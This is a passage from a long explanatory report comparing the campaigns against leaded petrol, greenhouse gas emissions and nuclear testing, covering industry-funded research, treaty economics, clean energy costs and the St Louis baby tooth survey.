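Midgley told chemists in April 1925 that no other available material could do the job. Many historians later accepted this, but Kovarik found company papers that contradict it. Petrol containing 10 to 20 per cent alcohol resisted knock as well as leaded petrol did, and about two dozen other industrial countries used alcohol fuels. Blends with benzene, a liquid made from coal or oil, also worked. In 1925 Howard privately told Charles Kettering, General Motors' head of research, that these blends equalled or beat leaded petrol, and that Standard Oil's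 own blend sold too well around Baltimore and Washington to replace. Refiners were also learning to make petrol that knocked less without additives.

Lead added about a cent to the cost of a gallon of petrol. The Ford Motor Company told a member of the medical committee that alcohol reportedly cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon to produce, so a gallon of a 10 per cent blend would have contained 1 to 2 cents' worth of alcohol and a tenth of a gallon less petrol. Lead's cost advantage was therefore small, if Ford, a competitor of General Motors, was right. Supply was a more serious obstacle, because alcohol would have had to make up at least a tenth of the nation's fuel.

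The companies had other reasons to prefer lead. Ethyl owned the patents on using lead in petrol, whereas anyone could sell alcohol. In 1923 Midgley calculated that a fifth of the petrol market, at 3 cents a gallon, would bring in about $36 million a year. The geochemist Clair Patterson wrote in *Lead Pollution*, an essay from the late 1960s, that refiners could buy an additive out of current funds, while better refining required large investments that would take many years to pay off. General Motors had originally seen lead as a transition to alcohol fuel because it expected oil to run short, but new oilfields in the late 1920s removed that worry.

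The 1925 conference never compared these options. According to the *New York World*, its organisers had planned to hear from inventors of other additives but decided at the last minute that the subject was outside their remit. Workable alternatives to lead were already on sale, but no government required refiners to use them. With CFCs, by contrast, companies had to develop most of the replacements under the threat of regulation.

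### How the industry kept control of the evidence

Robert Kehoe, a young doctor whom General Motors had hired in 1924, promised the conference that sales would stop if anyone showed an actual hazard. DuPont later made a similar pledge about CFCs. These reasonable-sounding promises let the companies keep selling until their critics had proof, and the critics had little money for research.

The lead industry had plenty. It built Kehoe a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, financed most of his research and paid his whole salary except for one dollar a year from the university, according to Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*. Kehoe was also Ethyl's medical director. For about four decades his laboratory produced most of what American doctors knew about lead in the general population. His argument had four steps:

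1. Everyone absorbs some lead from food, water and air, so its presence in the body is natural.
2. The body has mechanisms to cope with it, and gets rid of as much as it takes in.
3. Below a threshold, which he put at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults, lead does no harm.
4. The public is far below the threshold.

For the first step, Kehoe relied on workers at the Dayton plant who did not handle tetraethyl lead but still had lead in their blood. When critics objected that the whole plant was contaminated, he tested villagers outside Mexico City and found lead in them too, but they ate from pottery that contained it. For the second step, he measured the lead in people's food and excreta but not the lead they breathed in, so he could not tell whether some of it stayed in the body. His threshold was the point at which a doctor could see symptoms, so he could not use it to rule out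 slower or subtler damage.

Some of these may have been honest mistakes. Needleman notes that lead contaminated the instruments, chemicals and air of nearly every laboratory that studied it, which made ordinary levels hard to distinguish from natural ones. In most fields, though, a rival laboratory would have looked for a cleaner comparison group. Fossil fuel companies later demanded similar proof when they cast doubt on climate science, but they never had such a monopoly on the research.

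### Patterson's snow and Needleman's teeth

Patterson, who worked at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), came to the subject by accident. He was calculating the age of the Earth from the lead that uranium leaves behind as it decays, and he kept finding far too much lead in his samples. He built a laboratory with filtered air and purified chemicals to keep out the excess lead. He could then measure traces of lead that contamination had hidden from other researchers.

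In 1965 Patterson argued that the lead levels Kehoe called normal were merely typical. Caltech's *Lead*, a summary published that October, gives his main figures. The average American had 0.25 parts per million of lead in the blood, and doctors recognised poisoning at 0.5 to 0.8. People's bodies held roughly 100 times the natural amount of lead. A city dweller absorbed about 10 micrograms a day from the air, compared with a natural level of 0.004. Patterson inferred the natural levels from how related metals, such as calcium and barium, pass from soil into plants and animals, so the factor of 100 was an estimate.

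His evidence on where the lead came from was more direct. Lead from Los Angeles air, San Diego petrol and snow on a remote Californian mountain had the same mix of isotopes (atoms of one element with different weights), while prehistoric lead from the nearby ocean floor had a different mix. Patterson also went to Greenland, where each year's snow buries the last. Murozumi and Patterson, in *Concentration of Common Lead in Greenland Snow*, describe seven samples of 100 gallons each, taken at ten-year intervals:

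| Year of snowfall | Lead, in billionths of a gram per kilogram of snow |
|---|---|
| 1904 to 1944 | 50 to 150 |
| 1954 | About 300 |
| 1964, site reached on foot | 700 |
| 1964, site reached by petrol vehicle | 2,500 |

Murozumi and Patterson warned that the highest value might be an error, because the vehicle had towed the sample home through its own exhaust. They proposed going back to sample more remote sites with cleaner equipment. The later measurements showed that lead had risen slowly for two centuries and then tripled in the two decades after about 1940. A further study by Patterson's group, *Natural concentrations of lead in ancient Arctic and Antarctic ice*, confirmed a roughly 300-fold rise over 3,000 years.

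Kehoe reviewed Patterson's 1965 paper for the journal and recommended publishing it so that other experts could refute it. The paper cost Patterson his contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, which he lost after turning down research money from Ethyl. But a Senate committee heard both men in 1966, and Kehoe's assurances had less influence after that.

The snow proved that people had spread lead across the hemisphere, but not whether ordinary amounts hurt anyone. Evidence of harm came from Herbert Needleman, who studied children's teeth because blood tests are a poorer guide to past exposure. *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children with elevated dentine lead* (1979) compared 58 children with high lead in their teeth to 100 with low lead, none of them diagnosed with lead poisoning. The high-lead children did significantly worse on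 an intelligence test and on measures of attention and language, and none of 39 other variables explained the gap. Teachers rated all 2,146 children whose teeth the team had analysed, and reported more behaviour problems at each higher level of lead.

A study of this kind can never rule out every other cause. Scientists working with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data, but official inquiries cleared him. *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children* notes that a 1990 analysis, which Needleman co-authored, pooled twelve later studies and supported the finding.

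### Health and catalytic converters

Needleman's study came too late to explain why the United States began removing lead. The EPA had issued its first limits in 1973, and the first cars built for unleaded petrol went on sale soon after.

Those cars were a response to smog. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required cuts of 90 per cent in three other exhaust pollutants, and General Motors decided that the best way to comply was a catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust system that uses platinum to break them down. Lead coats the platinum and ruins it. General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, after at least four years of work on converters, so it no longer earned anything from lead. Ethyl and DuPont still wanted to sell the additive, but one of the most powerful companies in the country now needed petrol without it.

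The EPA therefore had to write two rules, one to make unleaded petrol available for new cars with catalytic converters and one to reduce the lead in other petrol on health grounds. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, Bridbord and Hanson (2009) recall that the health rule, which they drafted in their first full-time jobs, nearly failed. A lobbyist offered Hanson a better-paid position, and industry representatives tried to discredit Bridbord with the head of the agency. Opponents argued that the rule was unnecessary because lead would disappear as old cars wore out. The EPA issued the rule in December 1973, after the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, won a court order forcing it to decide. Ethyl sued and won in 1974, but the full appeals court reversed that decision in 1976 and held that the law allowed precautions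 without proof of harm.

Rough arithmetic supports Bridbord and Hanson, though they have an obvious interest in stressing the health rule. The average gallon contained 2.2 grams of lead in 1973. By 1985 unleaded petrol made up 60 per cent of sales, mainly because of converters. If the other 40 per cent had kept its old lead content, the average gallon would still have held about 0.9 grams. But the EPA had already brought leaded petrol down to 1.1 grams per gallon, and it cut the limit to 0.5 in July 1985 and 0.1 in January 1986. That left an average of about 0.04 grams across all petrol. Converters can therefore account for roughly 60 per cent of the reduction, and limits on leaded petrol for most of the rest. The two measures also reinforced each other, since refiners and filling stations had to prepare for unleaded petrol anyway.

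By 1985 the agency could also estimate the harm in dollars. Its cost-benefit analysis estimated that the new limit would cost refiners about $600 million in 1986 and bring benefits of about $7.8 billion. Three-quarters of the benefits came from lower blood pressure in adults, which was the least certain item, but the rest still came to about three times the cost. In the 1970s, refiners and lead companies had warned that the rules endangered as many as 50 refineries, but Bridbord and Hanson know of only one closure that was blamed on the rules, that of a small, old refinery.

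The median level of lead in the blood of American children aged one to five fell by 96 per cent between 1976 and 2018, according to EPA figures that Drollette cites in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The phase-out of leaded petrol probably explains much of this decline, since the steepest fall followed it and many other countries saw similar declines when they gave up leaded petrol. It doesn't explain all of the decline, because manufacturers also removed lead from paint and food cans.

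None of this could have happened under the law of 1925. Bridbord and Hanson point out that before 1970 no federal agency had clear authority to protect the public from pollution. Even with better evidence, the Surgeon General could only have asked Ethyl to keep its promise.

### Britain and the last countries

Britain offers a partial test of the health case on its own, because European rules did not require catalytic converters on new cars until the early 1990s. The Campaign for Lead-Free Air (CLEAR) drew support from donors and the press, and Honeysuckle Magazine dates the national effort to 1979–1983. In April 1983 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an official advisory body, recommended a move to unleaded petrol, and the government accepted at once.

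Drivers took longer to change. Unleaded petrol cost more, and the chancellor, Nigel Lawson, resisted raising the tax on leaded petrol, although his later budgets made unleaded cheaper. Europe did not ban most leaded petrol until 2000. CLEAR's campaign shows that concern for children's health could win a government's promise before converters were compulsory. However, West Germany was already pressing its neighbours to adopt converters to protect its forests, which may also have contributed to the promise.

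Poorer countries kept leaded petrol longer because it was cheaper to produce. In 1996 the World Bank recommended a worldwide phase-out and estimated that the savings in health care would be more than ten times the cost. The UN Environment Programme then led a long campaign with governments, charities and companies. According to the BBC's *Climate change*, the campaign strongly emphasised the harm to children. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

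## Climate change

Refiners could remove the lead from petrol and keep selling the fuel, but they cannot remove the carbon, because burning it releases much of the fuel's energy. Burning carbon always produces carbon dioxide (CO₂), the most important of the greenhouse gases, which trap heat near the Earth's surface. Coal, oil and gas still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy.

The campaign to limit these gases has had more scientific backing and more supporters than either the ozone or the lead campaign. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988 to assess the science, and the panel has grown steadily more certain that people are warming the planet. In September 2019, several million people joined school strikes and marches. Yet global emissions are now more than 50% higher than in 1990.

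### From Rio to Antalya

Governments adopted the United Nations climate convention in May 1992 and opened it for signature at a summit in Rio de Janeiro the next month. The United States was the first industrialised country to ratify it, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. The convention contained no binding emissions cuts, which governments left to later treaties.

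In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution urging President Clinton to reject any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that limited rich countries' emissions without new commitments from developing countries in the same period. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein interprets this as advice to accept no limits at all, because developing countries were very unlikely to agree and even the Montreal Protocol had given them later deadlines.

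In Kyoto that December, negotiators nonetheless set targets for industrial countries alone. Together, these countries had to bring their emissions about 5 per cent below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012, and the United States had to cut its own by 7 per cent. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998, but Congress barred the EPA from spending money to carry it out. In 2001 President George W. Bush cited the Senate's 95–0 vote as evidence of a consensus against Kyoto. In *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”*, the environmental lawyer Magraw (2008) points out that the Senate never voted on the protocol itself, because neither president submitted it. Kyoto came into force without the United States in 2005.

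The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced negotiated targets with pledges that each government sets for itself, and a government that misses its pledge faces no penalty. In 2025 the world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of CO₂, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) figures in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). If governments kept all their current pledges, emissions would fall by 11 to 15 per cent by 2035. UNEP's most ambitious remaining path requires a 45 per cent cut by then. On that path, warming still passes 1.5°C, the stricter Paris goal, but returns to it by 2100. UNEP expects 2.6°C of warming this century if governments keep their pledges and 2.8°C under current policies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026).

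The annual climate conference, held in Antalya in November 2026, ended without its main agreement. Its decisions require consensus, but a few countries blocked any wording on fossil fuels and a larger group rejected a text that left fossil fuels out, according to the European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026).

The United States left the Paris Agreement during Donald Trump's first presidency, rejoined in 2021, and left again on 27 January 2026, according to Harvard EELP, an environmental law programme. Its withdrawal from the 1992 convention takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' official notice, *United States of America* (2026). The EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) withdrew the agency's 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases endanger the public. The EPA had needed that conclusion to limit vehicle emissions,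 and it repealed those limits at the same time.

### Sunstein's comparison of Montreal and Kyoto

The United States pressed for strong controls on ozone-depleting chemicals while Britain, France and Italy urged caution, but the two sides switched positions on climate change. Sunstein concludes that neither American indifference to the environment nor Republican presidents can fully explain the difference, and instead examines the costs and benefits American officials expected each treaty to have for their country.

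The Montreal figures come from the EPA in the late 1980s and are in billions of 1985 dollars. The Kyoto figures are based on work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer and are in billions of 1990 dollars.

| | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, with all parties | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Montreal's cuts, by the US alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto, with all parties | 12 | 325 | −313 |
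| Kyoto's cuts, by the US alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

The benefits of the Montreal Protocol came largely from preventing skin cancer. The EPA projected more than five million skin cancer deaths by 2165 without controls, and 200,000 with a 50 per cent cut in CFCs.

Unlike the countries in the earlier payoff table, the United States would have gained by acting alone on ozone. Its cuts would have cost $21 billion and brought it $1,373 billion in benefits. A treaty would have nearly tripled the benefit at no extra cost.

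The Kyoto Protocol was worse than an ordinary collective action problem, because the United States stood to lose $313 billion even if every party complied. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that the treaty would reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. It did not limit developing countries' emissions, which were growing fastest, and it required industrial countries only to cut theirs to slightly below 1990 levels.

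Sunstein infers that a government will favour a treaty if its country would gain by acting alone and gain still more by acting with others. If the country would lose either way, the government will probably stay out. Powerful private groups could lead a government to oppose a treaty in the first case, and strong public demand could lead it to join in the second. Montreal and Kyoto both fit these predictions, but they are a weak test because in each case the country would either gain both ways or lose both ways. Neither shows what a government does when its country would lose by acting alone but gain if everyone acted. Sunstein thinks a better climate treaty that included developing countries might put governments in that position.

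The same economists' damage estimates suggest why such a treaty would still be hard to get. They expected warming of 2.5°C to cost India 4.9 per cent of its national income and Africa 3.9 per cent, but the two largest emitters, the United States and China, only 0.45 per cent and 0.22 per cent. The figure for western Europe was 2.8 per cent, which fits its greater enthusiasm.

Sunstein proposed bringing in developing countries and letting all countries trade emission permits, so that emissions would be cut wherever it was cheapest. Global trading would have reduced the American cost of Kyoto from $325 billion to $91 billion, still far above the $12 billion benefit. Orszag and Dinan (2008), of the Congressional Budget Office, replied that cheaper cuts would do little to change which countries benefit from them. They thought the United States would be more likely to act if it saw emission cuts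 as insurance against a catastrophe.

Sunstein also admits that California was an exception. In 2006 it passed a law to return its emissions to the 1990 level by 2020, although one state's cuts could barely affect the climate. Its legislators may have hoped that other governments would copy them and that the law would make clean technology cheaper.

### Magraw's objections

Magraw, who worked for the US government from 1992 to 2001, considers cost-benefit estimates of Kyoto so speculative that they are meaningless. Nobody could say how likely a cataclysm such as a halt to the Gulf Stream was, or put a price on the loss of a culture. The results also depend on the discount rate, the percentage by which economists reduce the value of a benefit for each year it is delayed. A benefit of $100 that arrives in a century is worth $37 today at a rate of 1 per cent and 76 cents at 5 per cent.

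Sunstein's comparison depends partly on the discount rate. The EPA chose a fairly low rate for ozone, which gave heavy weight to cancers far in the future, and Sunstein agrees that a lower rate could dramatically raise the estimated benefits of climate policy. The gap between the two treaties is therefore less certain than it appears from the figures, but it is very large, since the American benefits of Kyoto would have to be 27 times higher just to match the costs.

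Magraw's objection to judging Kyoto in isolation is harder to answer. Kyoto's supporters saw it as one step in a series. Developing countries had refused to accept binding targets before the industrial countries, which had caused most of the problem, showed that they would cut their own emissions. If American cuts had brought China and India into a later treaty, Kyoto's benefits would have included that treaty's effects. Sunstein mentions this possibility, but the figures don't include it.

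Magraw also doubts that such estimates had much influence on American policy. Federal agencies had different legal duties and reached their positions by bargaining. The Congresses of the time opposed new regulation, the Bush administration had close ties to the oil industry, and a treaty needed the votes of two-thirds of senators present. The Senate would not even approve the Law of the Sea convention, which the security establishment, industry, environmentalists and two presidents supported. When one of Magraw's staff asked Bush in 2001 why he would not sign Kyoto, Bush reportedly answered that "it wouldn't be cool". Magraw heard this from three people who were there, but they remembered the wording differently.

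The Law of the Sea example is the most damaging to Sunstein's argument. The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously in March 1988, and Magraw dates its hostility to environmental treaties from the mid-1990s. Part of the difference between the Senate's responses to Montreal and Kyoto may therefore be due to this change in attitude. But Sunstein's argument requires only that senators had a general sense that Kyoto was a bad bargain, not that they had studied the economists' estimates. In their resolution, they objected to the same economic harm and exemptions that made those estimates unfavorable.

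### The campaign of doubt

Oil, coal and car companies formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose limits on emissions. In 1995 its own technical advisers wrote in a draft paper that the science of the greenhouse effect was well established and that the sceptics' rival theories were unconvincing. The coalition dropped the passage on the sceptics before it circulated the paper, and continued to tell the public that the science was too uncertain to justify action.

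Exxon's scientists began projecting warming in the late 1970s. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared those projections with later temperatures and found most of them accurate. On average, the scientists had expected about 0.2°C of warming per decade. In October 1997, two months before the Kyoto conference, Exxon's chief executive Lee Raymond told an audience in Beijing that the Earth was cooler than it had been 20 years earlier.

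In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobby, drafted a plan to recruit and train scientists who would stress doubt to journalists. The plan defined victory as the point when average citizens "understand" the uncertainties in climate science. It leaked to the *New York Times* that April.

Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times*, by the environmental policy scholar Jesse Reynolds, accepts that CFC makers never mounted a campaign of doubt comparable to the fossil fuel industry's, but attributes the difference to their commercial position. They had substitutes in development and many other products, whereas many energy companies sell little except fossil fuels. On this view, the fossil fuel industry campaigned largely because it had so much to lose. The CFC maker DuPont also demanded more proof until its commercial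 prospects changed, which supports this explanation.

Cost was also a strong argument on its own. In 1997 American business groups spent a reported $13 million on advertisements against the Kyoto treaty with the slogan "It's not global and it won't work". The slogan concerned fairness and effectiveness rather than the science. The spread of doubt in the United States also cannot explain why China and India refused targets. Sunstein adds that many of the countries that accepted targets had promised little beyond what economic changes had already achieved.

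Nobody can completely separate the effect of the campaign to cast doubt on climate science from the effect of the cost of replacing fossil fuels, because voters who doubt the danger also see less benefit in paying to avoid it. The campaign probably delayed American policy and helped make climate a partisan issue. Cost explains more of the worldwide result, since it affected every country, including those where few people questioned the science.

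### Acid rain

American power companies fought limits on acid rain throughout the 1980s and argued that the science was unsettled. Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which turns to acid in clouds and falls as rain that damages lakes and forests. In 1990 Congress capped power plants' total sulphur dioxide emissions at roughly half their 1980 level and let the companies trade allowances, each permitting one ton.

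Suppose one plant can remove a ton of sulphur dioxide for $100 and another for $500. If the first removes an extra ton and sells the spare allowance to the second for $300, each is $200 better off and the air is just as clean. Sunstein credits this trading with saving billions of dollars. Power plants' emissions fell from nearly 16 million tons in 1990 to about 5 million in 2010 and less than 1 million in 2020, although later rules and cheap natural gas caused part of the decline.

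Companies could comply with sulphur limits and keep burning coal, either by buying low-sulphur coal from Wyoming or by fitting scrubbers, which wash sulphur out of the smoke. They had no comparably cheap way to deal with CO₂. This suggests that the industry's resistance was not enough to stop a law when the remedy was affordable. But acid rain also differs from climate change in that much of the damage from American sulphur fell on the United States, so the country could gain by acting alone.

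### Solar power and batteries

Replacing fossil fuels has since become much cheaper. The International Renewable Energy Agency found that the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90 per cent, from 46 US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to 4.4 cents in 2023. According to the research firm BloombergNEF, the price of lithium-ion battery packs fell from more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2010 to $115 in 2024.

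Solar panels get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. The price has dropped by about 20 per cent each time the total number ever produced has doubled. Ten doublings at that rate leave the price at 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, of its starting level. But power from early panels cost far more than power from coal, so few people would have bought enough panels to bring the price down without help.

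Governments subsidised the early growth of solar power. A German law passed in 2000 required grid companies to buy solar power for 20 years at about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, several times the market price, and to spread the cost over their customers' bills. Chinese companies, with support from local and national government, built factories to supply Germany and the countries that copied its policy, and China later subsidised solar power at home. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik estimated in 2018 that policies to expand the market accounted for about 60 per cent of the fall in panel prices between 1980 and 2012.

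The threat of a limit on CFCs led companies to develop substitutes, whereas governments made solar power cheap while leaving fossil fuels mostly unrestricted. Subsidizing solar power also turned what Wilson called entrepreneurial politics into client politics, because a subsidy spreads a small cost over many customers and gives a few companies a strong reason to defend it.

Cheap clean power has helped slow the growth of world emissions. According to Carbon Brief, emissions grew by 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 and have grown by 0.8 per cent a year since 2016. If the earlier rate had continued, the world would have emitted roughly 5 billion tonnes more in 2025 than it did. The slowdown also has other causes, including the pandemic.

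The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that CO₂ emissions from fossil fuels will fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles are meeting two-thirds of the growth in energy demand. But the conflict in Iran has also cut oil use, and coal emissions are still rising. The researchers conclude that clean energy is not yet growing fast enough for a lasting decline.

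### The American reversal

Events in the United States have tested how well these gains survive without political support. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered large tax credits for clean energy. In July 2025, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act began to phase out the credits for wind and solar power and restricted others.

*Glass Half Full* (Bermel, 2026) models the American power sector from 2025 to 2035 under both sets of policies. It projects that the newer policies, which also leave out the Biden administration's power plant rules, would deliver 74 per cent of the new clean capacity and 67 per cent of the emission cuts expected under the older ones. Bermel notes that most of the tax credits are still in force, so the projections do not show how clean energy would fare without support.

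Measures of American clean energy investment show different trends. Spending on clean energy and transport was $59 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 22 per cent less than a year before and the fourth consecutive year-on-year fall, according to Clean Investment Monitor's *US Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Nearly half of that was purchases by households and businesses, including electric cars, which lost their tax credit in 2025. The finance company Crux, which counts capital spending on clean energy and manufacturing, expects a record $180 billion for 2026, according to Acharya's *Renewable investments to hit record despite Trump cuts, report says* (2026). Some of this activity would otherwise have happened later, because developers rushed to begin 170 gigawatts of projects before a deadline in July 2026.

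Manufacturing has responded with a similar delay. American capacity to make solar cells and battery cells roughly doubled between early 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to Clean Investment Monitor's *The State of US Clean Energy Supply Chains in 2026* (2026), even as policy changes lowered forecasts of long-term demand. Meanwhile, new manufacturing projects and investment dropped sharply in many clean industries, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How OBBBA Reshaped U.S. Clean Tech Manufacturing, in Charts*. The full effect of the 2025 law will therefore take several years to appear.

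Congress could withdraw a subsidy, but it could not bring the price of solar panels back up to its 2010 level. Most of the places where people now install them are also outside American jurisdiction. The Global Carbon Project estimates that China accounts for half of the emissions avoided worldwide through renewable energy and electric vehicles.

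## Nuclear weapons: the test ban and the freeze

In the 1950s only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were testing nuclear weapons, so a test ban needed far fewer participants than a climate treaty, which needs the consent of nearly every country. In 1963 those three agreed to stop the tests that spread radioactive fallout around the world. Twenty years later a much larger American campaign asked the two superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. They never negotiated such an agreement, and historians still disagree about whether the campaign changed anything else.

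### Fallout from the Pacific

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It released as much energy as 15 million tons of TNT, more than twice what its designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat outside the official danger zone. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died that September. More than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against nuclear weapons.

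The fishermen, like the lead workers who died in 1924, had received a concentrated dose, and a government could respond by promising a larger danger zone. But that could not protect people from the much smaller dose that was reaching everyone. A big explosion lifts strontium-90, a radioactive form of strontium, into the stratosphere, and rain and snow bring it down over the following years. Strontium behaves chemically like calcium, so it passes from soil to grass to cow's milk, and from milk into children's bones and teeth. Strontium-90 takes about 28 years to lose half its radioactivity.

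The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, was already measuring strontium-90 in bones from autopsies, but few people outside the government knew. In 1956 a report by the US Public Health Service suggested that the St Louis area was a "hot spot" for fallout. Two years later doctors, scientists and other residents founded the Committee for Nuclear Information there. More than half of its 185 charter members were women, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia.

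### The baby teeth of St Louis

In August 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed in *Nature* that scientists around the world should collect children's milk teeth and measure the strontium-90 in them. The Committee for Nuclear Information in St Louis began doing so that December. Its leaflet *Baby Tooth Survey* describes how the work was divided. Volunteers handed out forms through schools, libraries and drugstores, asked parents for background information, and catalogued the teeth. Washington University's dental school measured the strontium-90, with a federal grant of $197,454. Children who gave a tooth received a button, and children's television programmes promoted the scheme so well that 10,000 teeth arrived in one month in 1960. The survey's first scientific report, *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth* (1961), covered 20,439 teeth. The survey had collected more than 300,000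 by the time it closed, around 1970.

Teeth suited the purpose because the crown of a tooth, once formed, stops exchanging minerals with the body and keeps a permanent record of the diet at that time. Rosenthal, in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*, describes how the laboratory related teeth to milk. The strontium-90 in a tooth was simply a constant, K, times the strontium-90 in local milk, with both measured per gram of calcium. For a bottle-fed child's incisor, K has two parts:

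- About 32 per cent of the crown forms before birth. The mother's whole diet contains about 1.6 times as much strontium-90 as milk does, but her body filters out most of it, and only 0.18 of that level reaches the fetus.
- The other 68 per cent forms after birth, when the baby lives on milk and its teeth take up strontium at about 0.8 of the level in the milk.

K is therefore 0.32 × 1.6 × 0.18 + 0.68 × 0.8, or about 0.64, close to the 0.63 Rosenthal reports. The average levels in St Louis incisors, measured in picocuries, rose steeply. A picocurie is a unit of radioactivity equal to about two atomic decays a minute.

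| Child's year of birth | Strontium-90 per gram of calcium |
|---|---|
| 1952–1954 | 0.45 |
| 1956 | 2.19 |
| 1957 | 2.79 |
| 1958 | 3.46 |
| Late 1963 to early 1964 | 10.6 |

*Incisors in the heartland* (Mangano, 2011) reports the survey's best-known result, that children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950. The multiple is so large partly because the level in 1950 was close to zero. This result cannot have influenced the 1963 treaty, because children start to lose their incisors at about six, so those born in 1963 did not start losing theirs until about 1969. In 1963 the committee announced a thirty-fold rise since 1951, which must have been based partly on other data, such as measurements of milk.

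The teeth proved exposure to fallout, much as Patterson's Greenland snow did for lead, and that was evidently enough to alarm parents. None of these figures showed that anyone had fallen ill. The survey did not follow the donors to see who developed cancer, and about eight years after the treaty Rosenthal still described the biological effect of such doses as unknown. Mangano cites a federal estimate from 2002 of 15,000 American cancer deaths from fallout, but nobody could have identified the individual victims.

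### Why underground tests continued

The three nuclear powers stopped testing in the autumn of 1958 and began negotiating a permanent ban on all tests. This pause began some weeks before the tooth survey did, although the Missouri Encyclopedia suggests that the survey probably helped bring it about. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States soon followed. Heavy testing over the next 15 months produced much of the strontium-90 that later appeared in the teeth of children born in 1963.

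The negotiators' main technical problem was how each side could tell whether the other was cheating. Debris from an explosion in the air drifts across borders, where aircraft can collect it. American aircraft discovered the first Soviet bomb this way in 1949. Underwater explosions send sound through whole oceans. But an explosion deep underground may release only a tremor, and the instruments of the time often could not distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake. In 1959 American physicists calculated that a country could muffle the tremor by setting off the bomb in a large cavern.

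The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet government regarded inspectors as spies. By early 1963 it had offered two or three visits a year, while the Americans had reduced their demand to seven. If a country had 100 unexplained tremors a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random, seven visits would give them a 31 per cent chance of reaching at least one test, and three visits a 14 per cent chance. In practice they would choose better than that, but neither number of visits would have made cheating very risky, and the two governments never agreed on a number.

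The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom gave up on a full test ban. The treaty they signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris left the testing country, and it needed no inspectors because each side could watch for violations from outside the other's territory.

The treaty allowed underground tests partly because they were hard to detect and partly because the American military chiefs supported it only on condition that the country kept up an active programme of such tests. President Kennedy agreed to the condition, and the Senate then approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. A full ban would have been harder to verify and would also have ended tests that both governments wanted to continue, so it is hard to say which obstacle mattered more.

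The treaty reduced the harm that parents had complained about. In St Louis milk, strontium-90 averaged 20 picocuries per gram of calcium in the first half of 1964 and about 9 from 1967. Rosenthal noticed that the level then fell more slowly than radioactive decay alone would predict, and inferred that fresh strontium was still arriving. France and China, which had not signed, were still testing in the atmosphere. The treaty did little to slow the arms race. The United States set off about 700 more nuclear explosions underground before it stopped testing in 1992.

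Accounts of the survey's influence vary widely. The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) claims that the study persuaded Kennedy to sign. PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage* is also admiring but acknowledges that Kennedy was already seeking a treaty when the results reached his science adviser. Kennedy had other motives, including the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and the fear that more countries would build bombs. The survey's part in winning public and Senate approval is easier to document. Eric Reiss, a physician at Washington University and the husband of the survey's director, presented its results to the Senate in support of the treaty. When Kennedy defended the treaty on television in July 1963, he spoke of children with cancer in their bones.

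### Forsberg's proposal

The freeze, which some AI campaigners now cite as a model, grew out of calls by several American peace groups in 1979 for the United States alone to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher who had worked at a peace research institute in Stockholm, told the groups that most Americans would agree with them if they asked the Soviet Union to stop as well. Her four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", published in April 1980, proposed that both countries first stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry them, and make reductions later.

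Forsberg and a colleague also drew up a four-year plan. The campaign would win over peace groups first, then churches, unions and professional bodies, and then the wider public, before entering electoral politics. It put its headquarters in St Louis to look less like a coastal protest movement.

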